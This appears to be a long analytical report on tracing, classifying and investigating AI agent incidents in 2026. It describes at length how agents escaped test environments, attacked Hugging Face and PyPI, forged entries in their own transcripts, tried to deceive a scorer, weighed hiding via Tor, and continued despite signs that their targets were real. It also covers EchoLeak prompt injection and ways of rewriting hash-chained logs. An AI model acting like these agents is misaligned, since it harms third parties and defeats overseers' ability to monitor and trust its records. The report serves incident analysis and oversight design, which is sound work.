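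Michael Poznansky's *Revisiting Plausible Deniability* distinguishes hiding the state's role from hiding what its leader knew. A leader can keep the second kind of deniability after losing the first. For example, a government could admit that an AI agent came from one of its laboratories but still claim that no minister had heard of it. Outsiders would then be unable to complete the last step of the formula for the cost of silence.

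A state can deny involvement in an attack without addressing the specifics of the accusation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Chinese officials responded, in substance, that China opposes hacking and that accusations need evidence. This amounted to a denial, but it did not address any account, target or date in the report.

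Anthropic was far better placed to trace its incident than the people who found the German wiki. It had the logs, so it knew which model the intruders had used and through which accounts. But the link to the Chinese state was Anthropic's own assessment, and the company published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check it. Publishing more might have shown the next group what to avoid. So even an accuser with all the developer's records may be unable to refute a denial in public, although it may convince governments in private.

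A developer's records are also incomplete on motive. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* describes a campaign that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. OpenAI linked the campaign to China but said it could not determine why its operators chose an American model over a Chinese one.

### Identifiers attached to agents

Tracing would be easier if more agents identified themselves in a way that others could check. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, records that ChatGPT identifies itself to websites by network address and by user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Centinel Analytica's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that this text proves nothing, because anyone can send it. Centinel, which checks web traffic for site owners, treats a request with only this text as unverified.

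A digital signature is much harder to fake. ChatGPT agent, a product that browses websites for its users, attaches one to each request, as Willison describes. OpenAI keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a fixed web address. The agent's software calculates the signature from the secret key and parts of the request. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature against the request. Nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes, and changing the signed parts of the request makes the check fail.

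| Identifier | What a genuine one shows | Who could remove it | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in a post | What the agent calls itself | The agent | Anyone |
| User-agent string | Which program claims to be calling | Whoever controls the request | Anyone |
| Network address | Which network the request came from | Anyone who uses another network as a relay | Almost nobody, but customers of one service may share an address |
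| Digital signature | That someone with the secret key approved the request | The developer, or an agent that controls its own requests | Only someone who has obtained the key |

Signatures in a commercial product would not have exposed the agents on DseWiki, because those agents were part of OpenAI's internal work. A developer can leave its training runs unsigned, and one that wanted to be able to deny involvement in an incident would have a reason to. A law requiring signatures would have to cover training and testing as well as products.

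The agents might also remove a signature themselves. On the wiki they discussed hiding their behaviour and using Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. A developer could prevent this by adding the signature at a gateway that all its agents' requests must pass through. According to Willison, OpenAI appears to have had such a gateway. The agents found a way to send forbidden requests through it, but a gateway that signed every request would have signed those too. An agent that bypassed the gateway, as an escaped one might, would leave no signature.

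The website also has to keep the evidence. A wiki running software from the early 2000s would not check a signature, and ordinary server logs often leave out the part of the request that contains it. To check a signature months later, an investigator would also need the public key that was in use when the request was made. The developer controls the page where it publishes its keys and may have replaced them since, so an independent archive should hold copies. Without one, a developer could dispute an old signature and nobody could check it.

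None of this binds a person who runs an open-weight model privately, or a state that wants to stay hidden. Neither has to sign its requests, and an unsigned request could also come from an ordinary person using a web browser. Either could also send requests under another party's signature without stealing a key. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as one that end users can control, so the signature identifies the product that made a request but not the user who directed it. If an intelligence service opened a ChatGPT account under a false name, its agent's requests would carry genuine OpenAI signatures, and only OpenAI could look up the account.

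## Misbehaviour, misuse or operating error

An outsider who has traced an intrusion to a developer's agent still has to find out why the agent did it. Suppose a company's server recorded a login with a stolen password, followed by a request for the whole customer database. At least four causes could leave that record:

- misbehaviour, in which the agent acted against the intentions of the people running it;
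- misuse, in which a person told it to break in;
- operating error, in which somebody connected a test machine to the internet by mistake and the agent treated a real company as part of the exercise;
- hostile text, in which an attacker hid instructions in an email or web page and the agent followed them, which security specialists call prompt injection.

The victim's records cannot separate these causes, because the difference lies in what happened before the agent arrived.

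| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | The agent carried on after clear signs that the act was out of bounds, and copies of it do the same in replays | Instructions that ordered or allowed the act | Whoever ran the agent; replays also need access to the model |
| Misuse | A prompt that asks for the intrusion, and an account or payment that leads to a person | A complete session with no such request | The developer, or only the user if the model is open-weight |
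| Operating error | Network settings that contradict the test plan | Signs that the agent broke through a working barrier | The developer, the testing firm or their cloud provider |
| Hostile text | The text itself, and a change of course just after the agent read it | A change of course before the agent read it | Whoever ran the agent, and the owner of the page or mailbox |

Evidence of hostile text is easy to lose because an attacker can take down a web page after the agent has read it. An attacker can also plant instructions in an agent's memory gradually. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that the six months for which EU law requires certain logs to be kept may end before anyone recognises such an attack.

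### What a reasoned classification requires

The causes can also combine. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore treat an incident as a chain with three kinds of link. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent met along the way. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, how it interpreted this, what it decided or how it acted. (The researchers use the word "cognitive" without assuming that agents think as people do.)

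In these terms, misuse, hostile text and a wrongly connected machine are contextual factors. Misbehaviour combines a cognitive error with whatever in the agent's training made the error likely. An investigator who stops at the first cause found will tend to blame the context, because a network setting is easier to check than the effects of training.

Investigators need different records to establish each of the three links. The user's prompt and the pages the agent read can establish a contextual factor, and the developer's notes on changes to the model can establish a system factor. Only the agent's actions, its written reasoning and details such as timestamps are relevant to all three.

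Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to users' email. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information establishes that Copilot's filters missed the hostile text, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft might fix the first problem by marking more clearly where each piece of text comes from, but the second would be a problem with the model itself. To find out which happened, investigators would need the model's written reasoning, the full activity logs and Microsoft's notes on its defences.

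To justify a classification, an investigator would look for misbehaviour, misuse and operating error among the incident's causes, cite the record that supports each one found, and say whether the incident would still have happened without it.

### How the label moves the blame

Each label implies that a different party has something to fix. If the model misbehaved, every copy may have the same fault, including those on sale. An operating error may be one wrong setting on one machine, and a contractor may have been responsible for it. If the model was misused, the user is at fault, and if hostile text misled it, the developer looks like a victim too.

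The label also affects where investigators look next. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, safety reporting is concerned with protecting outsiders from an AI system, and security reporting with protecting the system from attackers. Security reports therefore ask for more information about the attacker. If a developer files a case of misbehaviour as a security incident, investigators may spend their time looking for an attacker who does not exist. (The label can also decide whether the law requires a report at all.)

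### Anthropic's three labels

Anthropic changed its description of the Claude intrusions twice in less than six weeks. On 30 July 2026 it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is what this report calls misbehaviour. Anthropic gave several grounds:

- it had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude could arguably have been reasonable in taking real systems for simulated ones;
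- Claude reached the internet through an open connection, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out;
- Claude worked only on the task it had been set, which was to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text;
- the newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real.

The same post also contained contrary evidence. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI, wrote early in its run that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the system's clock showed the year 2026.

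The July label spread quickly. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, says that Claude gained access "due to a misconfiguration". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that the models at both companies seemed to be trying to finish their tests rather than pursue goals of their own. This fits either label, because a model can misbehave while pursuing its assigned task.

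On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". The company had still not established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, gave a fuller answer. It said the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

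The change rested largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of computer output from the PyPI run, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1 per cent that way.

The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points after editing the evidence the model could see. In replays that began just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, it said that the target might be real about 88 per cent of the time when given hints that the internet was real, up from about 11 per cent without them. But it went outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the hints. If the model had attacked because it wrongly believed the target was not real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

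One result fits the July account better. When the researchers inserted a line stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. So the model did respond to the difference between real and simulated targets, but only when the distinction was unambiguous.

The newest model, an internal research model, had stopped the attack on its own but continued it in most replays, so its good behaviour was partly luck.

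A separate incident makes operating error an even less satisfying explanation. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with an internet connection it had deliberately provided. The model submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports on the reviews that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. The institute found that the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

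This seems inconsistent with the PyPI replays, where a single plain statement stopped the upload. But the two experiments used different runs and wording, and Anthropic had found that timing also matters. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

The wrong connection was still a cause of the four Claude intrusions. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the machines had been offline, as intended. But a different model on the same machines might have done less harm. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The intrusions therefore involved both an operating error and misbehaviour by Anthropic's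 models, and the July label played down the misbehaviour.

We can't infer from one label that Anthropic chose it for that reason. The company attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly, and published the correction and the most damaging transcript itself. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on AI's role in Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation.

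### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents almost certainly did not mistake Hugging Face for part of their exercise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that the agents often wrote that they were going beyond what was allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigation found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

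The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called the flag. The investigators cite an estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task.

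The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by another route. They therefore spent days trying to learn about and deceive this scorer, which OpenAI had not set up. They searched Hugging Face for its code and for records of earlier test runs.

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. They had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent gave.

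| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The investigators think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records in order to study the scorer.

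The evidence supports several causes. The agents misbehaved by breaking explicit rules. The contextual factors were that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks and a shared server through which they could communicate. Agents may have mistaken assignments from other agents for instructions, which would make those assignments a little like hostile text. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings. Misuse is the only cause without support, because the original instructions told the agents to use the specified flaw and nothing else.

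### How much written reasoning can prove

The agents' actions support what they wrote. Some set up scripts to send the others details of the scorer after their own runs had ended, even though a faulty script could have made them fail. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no link between its servers and the test. The agents also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to see it.

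Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

One reason for caution is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its summary of that malicious change did not make clear that the change was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis, and nobody had time to check the motive tags closely.

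The third reason is that OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not replay its runs. Anthropic learned from replays that Mythos 5's stated belief did not explain its conduct. The investigators could not make the same check for about 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The transcripts are therefore good evidence of what the agents were looking for, but weaker evidence of why agents were willing to cross limits they had recognised.

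### Finding the cause in a complete record

Even a complete and honest log may not reveal what went wrong. In 2025 Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human annotators marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step. They were looking for the decisive error:

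**decisive error = the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have turned failure into success**

The researchers then asked AI models to find the same agent and step. They gave the models the whole log, gave it to them step by step, or had them repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. With the best method, the models identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than guessing.

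*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) greatly improved on this by having the model propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. The method still found the right step in only about 47 per cent of the logs from automatically assembled systems and 29 per cent of those from systems that people had designed.

Real incidents are in some ways harder than the benchmark's tasks, which have known answers and logs without forged entries. METR found forged records of actions in about 7 per cent of the Hugging Face transcripts, all apparently small tests. The benchmark also assumes that some agent's step was at fault, so applying it to the PyPI incident would mean choosing one of Claude's 1,881 actions, with no way to record that somebody had left the internet connected.

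If investigators of a real incident can run the model, they can test a proposed cause by replaying the run without that cause. Anthropic did this with every record available to it. It could explain much of how Mythos 5 went wrong but found no single root cause in the model's training.

### False labels

A government that orders an attack and then claims its AI agent strayed from its instructions admits that the attack happened and that the agent belonged to the state. If nobody has traced the attack to the government, it would do better to say nothing. This excuse becomes useful once others have traced the attack and are deciding how to respond.

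The condition in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* for when a false report benefits the reporter also applies here. V is now the difference between what the state would suffer for a deliberate attack and for an accident, and L is the extra penalty for an exposed lie. Calling a deliberate attack an accident benefits the state if the chance of exposure is below V / (V + L). If the state would lose 10 for a deliberate attack, 4 for an accident and a further 6 for an exposed lie, V and L are both 6, and the threshold is one half. Treating accidents leniently protects those who report honestly, but it also raises V and makes lying more attractive, because a state whose lie is believed gets the same leniency.

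The prompt that started the agent would usually expose the lie, but the state holds it and could forge another. Outsiders could still consider whether the target makes sense for an agent that strayed from its task. The agents in the 2026 incidents strayed towards things that might help with their tests. Axios reports, for example, that one of OpenAI's agents entered an outside system because the system held information related to the test. It would be harder to explain an agent that supposedly strayed from a harmless task into a defence ministry and copied only military plans. If the state let others run the model, they could also replay the task the state claimed to have set. If the model never strayed in a thousand replays, the state's story would be hard to believe.

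Blaming an incident on an AI malfunction has drawbacks for a state even if everyone believes the claim. The state has admitted that it cannot control its own AI, and the victim can demand compensation or an inspection. A second claim of an accident would be much less convincing than the first.

The opposite lie is to blame a user for a dangerous defect. A developer might do this to protect a product, or a government to protect an important company. If the model runs on the developer's servers, others can ask which account gave the order. A real user may have kept a copy of the conversation, and a developer that invented a user would have to fabricate records. The defect also remains in the product, so it may cause another incident with a customer who plainly asked for nothing harmful. The lie is much easier to tell for the developer of an open-weight model, who has no accounts to show.

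There is no publicly documented case of a state telling either lie about an AI agent. The nearest example of the second comes from a company and may not be a lie. Amazon attributed the December 2025 outage at its cloud business to user error, not AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Those permissions were a real cause, but so was the coding agent's decision to delete the live system. Amazon sells that agent, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the user's error.

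## Who holds the logs

In the Amazon outage, the company had built the coding agent, employed the engineer who used it and owned the cloud service it broke, so nearly every record of the event belonged to Amazon. Other incidents leave records with several parties, so a developer that wants to keep an incident quiet has to consider what records the others hold.

| Holder | Typical records | What they can establish | What they usually leave open |
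|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, written reasoning, actions, model version, internal alerts | Which model acted, on what instructions, and when staff received a warning | What happened on the victim's machines out of the agent's sight |
| Victim | Logins, server requests, network traffic, files left behind | When the intruder got in and what it reached or changed | Which model it was and what task it had |
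| Cloud provider | Accounts, bills, running times of machines, traffic volumes | Who rented a machine and which addresses it contacted | What the agent was trying to do |
| Outside evaluation firm | Test plan, network settings, sometimes transcripts | What the test allowed and whether a connection was open by mistake | What the developer did after hearing of the problem |
| Customer | Its own prompts, permissions and approvals | What the customer asked for and allowed | What the model did inside the developer's service |

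Perhaps few developers keep every record an investigator would want. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends recording each change to an agent's memory, the tools it could have used and those it did use, and the identity behind each action, which shows whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own. Combining several parties' logs also takes work because clocks on different machines show different times.

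### What the victim could reconstruct alone

The Hugging Face attack offers a test of Stone's claim that AI companies hold "almost all the evidence". Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 29 July 2026, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, and dated them from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

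According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. The company's own servers therefore cannot have been the source for the first two days. The actions came from a third party's machine, a sandbox (a closed space for running code) that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had set up. The agents had taken it over and used it as their base for the attack. While cutting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It then matched them with its own records and used an open-weight model to decipher commands that the agents had split up and encrypted.

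The timeline was detailed enough to show how cautiously the agents behaved, even without OpenAI's logs. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, as saying that the agent ran every destructive command to the cloud system in a mode that only simulates the effect.

Hugging Face could not identify the model before OpenAI came forward, and its account of how the agents got out of OpenAI's network relies on OpenAI's statement. Its summary refers to "the agent", but METR and Redwood later counted about 700. Hugging Face also inferred that the intruder was after test solutions, but the agents' reasoning suggests that their main target was the scorer.

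OpenAI's August technical report shows why a victim's records can be misleading. In one case, an agent got a public screenshot service to open a page that used a stolen credential to fetch data from Hugging Face, then read the data from the screenshot. Hugging Face's logs would presumably have shown a visit from the screenshot service. OpenAI could also report that the agents had found 14 working credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform.

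Stone's claim is therefore too strong about what happened, but roughly right about why it happened. Hugging Face established most of the attack's course with little help, but it depended on OpenAI for the agents' instructions and reasoning, and for anything about what OpenAI's staff knew. Hugging Face was also unusually capable for a victim and somewhat lucky, since the sandbox's logs could easily have been gone by the time it looked.

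The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their runs, so that "the entire research community can study what happened". According to Fortune (2026), he had personally asked for a redacted version and did not understand why leading developers weren't already analysing such logs themselves.

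### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read the agents' reasoning on terms that OpenAI largely set. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and published their report on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing on its scope.

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal server where agents left messages, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report for the first eleven days. Those days include 27 June, when, according to OpenAI, a security alert led its responders to agents misusing the server, and the responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

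The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. None covered what OpenAI's staff had known or when. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents from training, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the agents' further break-ins on OpenAI's network after 13 July.

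The data arrived in stages:

| Visit | Data | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. After a request, about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with time for questions about how OpenAI had selected it | Most of the agents' activity in the attack appeared to be missing |
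| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier ones | Nearly complete for the period |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader collection. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the rest would take substantial time. To measure how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then invited the team back to see a fuller set.

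With that set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one, and linked six more to a probable agent. They also found that agents had forged some entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search had missed. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public might never have heard about the forgeries.

The first selection, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, left out most of the relevant agents, and only a check by outsiders revealed how many. This does not show that OpenAI was holding back. It was still investigating the attack, and METR describes its staff as forthcoming.

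The same check is possible wherever two separate records describe one event. Its weakness here was that both records came from OpenAI. If a message had been missing from the board and its author's transcript was also missing, the sample could not have revealed the gap. Hugging Face's list of 17,600 actions would be a better comparison because OpenAI did not help compile it.

The investigators had to take some things on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that this was false, but they could only request data, not access the company's systems directly. They could not confirm OpenAI's reason for starting the period on 26 June. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task.

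OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only thirty verbatim. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether anything important was missing. They open the published report by stating that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. An agreement like this lets readers learn that something important was withheld, even when the material stays secret.

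METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit tenfold and switch off safety filters that stopped its model from analysing attack material. An investigator without the developer's cooperation would need a way to obtain the logs and another way to analyse them.

Relying on developers' goodwill can also affect how a report is written. The investigators disclose that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for acknowledging this, but a regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being shut out in future.

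### How a developer's logs can fail

The most obvious difficulty is volume. Even if a developer hands over everything, an outsider may still be unable to find the important part. OpenAI's copy of the message-board area contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these belonged to messages or shared files, which could be pieced together into some 70,000 items. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

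Large logs can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resets of the agents' containers, the closed environments they worked in, had erased it. Some transcripts also ended too early. They didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had happened to check the time. An estimated time is much weaker evidence of who knew what and when than a recorded one. A capable AI system with enough access may also alter the records of its own conduct.

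Logs also expire. The EU's six-month minimum for certain logs would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, which the company found only in August. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the law leaves open what developers must record about an agent's tools, memory or delegated tasks. A developer that prefers not to know about incidents can avoid learning much about them by keeping logs only briefly, and can present this as protecting its users' privacy.

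Selective release is harder to detect than a missing log. Forlini compared OpenAI's 37-page report with Hugging Face's slightly shorter one. Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's was almost entirely prose, left out the prompt given to the agents, and reproduced none of the messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. METR and Redwood partly filled the gap by describing the agents' instructions, but readers still can't check the wording.

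### Logs that reveal later edits

A developer could make its logs more believable without publishing them. The usual technique relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

Here H is the calculation, and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show the principle. In this example, H multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds 29 times the new entry, divides the total by 101 and keeps the remainder. The log records how many files an agent copied in each of three hours, and the chain starts from 1.

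| Hour | Files copied | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 × 1 + 29 × 3 = 104 | 3 |
| 2 | 250 | 17 × 3 + 29 × 250 = 7,301 | 29 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 × 29 + 29 × 5 = 638 | 32 |

Suppose an employee changes the 250 to 0. The second hash should then be 51, but the log still has 29, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice.

A careful employee would recalculate the later hashes too. The second becomes 51, the third becomes 2, and the altered log passes every internal check. The only sign of the edit is that the chain now ends in 2 instead of 32, which nobody can detect unless someone outside the company kept a copy of the original final hash. A developer could send its latest hash to a regulator every day. The regulator would learn almost nothing about the log's contents, but could later check whether the log it received was the one that existed when the hash was sent.

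(The arithmetic above is easy to cheat. Changing 250 to 149 leaves all three hashes as they were. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

A hash chain does not reveal entries that were never recorded. If the developer never records the second hour, the log contains only 3 and 5, the hashes are 3 and 95, and the chain is valid. The chain is also valid if an entry was false when it was recorded. A party that sends its hash to the regulator once a day can rewrite anything since the last deposit, so it has up to a day to decide what the log should contain. If it deletes the whole log, the regulator's copy of the hash proves only that a log existed.

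Other records can expose some omissions. A logger can write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that a pause stands out. If a victim's server has recorded a request from the developer's network and the chain contains no matching action, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Hash chains are most useful when somebody else holds a record to compare them with. There may be no such record of an incident that never left the developer's network.

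### Copies and people outside the developer's control

Depositing hashes does not stop a developer from destroying the log itself. To guard against that, an outside custodian needs a copy of the log. The custodian could store an encrypted copy while someone else holds the key, and open it only after a serious incident.

Developers have reasonable objections to this. Logs can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, and even METR's published report omits details such as the size of some agents' budgets. Logs may also contain customers' conversations, which European data-protection law requires companies to collect sparingly. They can also contain working attack methods and live passwords, and Hugging Face saw an advantage in having kept such material on its own machines during its analysis. An archive with copies from every large developer would be an exceptionally attractive target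 for thieves.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that an attacker might cause an incident at a competitor to force confidential information into a report. The paper distinguishes what a company must record from what it must disclose, and suggests different levels of detail for the public, technical investigators and courts. This answers much of the objection about trade secrets but doesn't remove the security risk, because someone still has to store the full record.

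A sensible compromise would be for the developer to deposit hashes continuously and full copies only when an alert or a complaint suggests an incident. Hashes are small and reveal almost nothing, and the full copies would cover days instead of years. But the developer usually sees the alert first, and if it decides the alert is trivial, it won't deposit the copy.

An embedded evaluator could also see the alert. This is an outside examiner who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its systems before any incident becomes public. The nearest example in the Hugging Face case is METR and Redwood's six-day investigation, which suggests what continuing access would have to include. The investigators needed to choose their own searches, because the company's first selection missed most of the activity. They also needed the message board as well as the transcripts. To establish what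 the company knew, they would have needed internal alerts and staff messages, which were outside their scope.

An evaluator with internal access would raise the chance of noticing incidents that outsiders can't see. In May 2026, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal server might have read the agents' first notes, if they were looking in the right place. They would then have needed to get the right people to listen, which the OpenAI team that spotted some of the messages did not manage to do.

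The trade-secret and security objections apply to on-site evaluators as well as to copies of the logs, though one vetted person reading logs on company premises is a smaller risk than an archive elsewhere. Independence is the more serious problem. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for years, and can stay only while the company agrees, has reasons to be tactful. A confidentiality agreement could make matters worse, because the public would assume that somebody was watching when the evaluator was forbidden to speak. An evaluator's presence makes silence riskier for the developer only if the evaluator can report a serious incident to a regulator without the developer's permission.

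### When writing things down creates liability

Even an honest company may prefer not to have a clear account of what went wrong, because a forensic report that explains an incident can become evidence against the company that paid for it.

The best evidence comes from ordinary data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Daniel Woods and Josephine Wolff interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often took charge of the investigation so that legal privilege, which keeps certain communications between lawyers and clients out of court, would protect its findings. To preserve privilege, lawyers restricted who could read the findings, discouraged recommendations and sometimes told investigators not to write a report at all. This could leave the people who had to repair the company's systems without a full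 explanation.

Companies have some reason to fear that what they write about an incident will be used against them. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report on its 2019 data breach, though the bank had argued that the report was privileged. Other companies may conclude from the decision that they should write less about their own incidents.

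No comparable study of AI developers exists, and OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this pattern. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and published a long account. California sued it over the attack less than three months later, which gives other companies' lawyers an argument for caution.

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to put their findings about an incident in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. It also calls on governments to clarify who is liable and to make voluntary reporting easier. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, so he has an interest in a larger role for insurers, but the incentive is real. It would apply only to companies that make a claim,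 though, and a company hiding an incident is unlikely to make one.

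## Telling concealment from honest delay

A complete log of an incident shows what the agent did, but not why the developer's staff waited before telling anyone. The delay after the Medicare break-in is unusually well documented, but people still disagree about whether it was honest.

### The Medicare break-in, day by day

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions like those users ask and expected it to answer from published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke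 into another agency's Medicare statistics portal.

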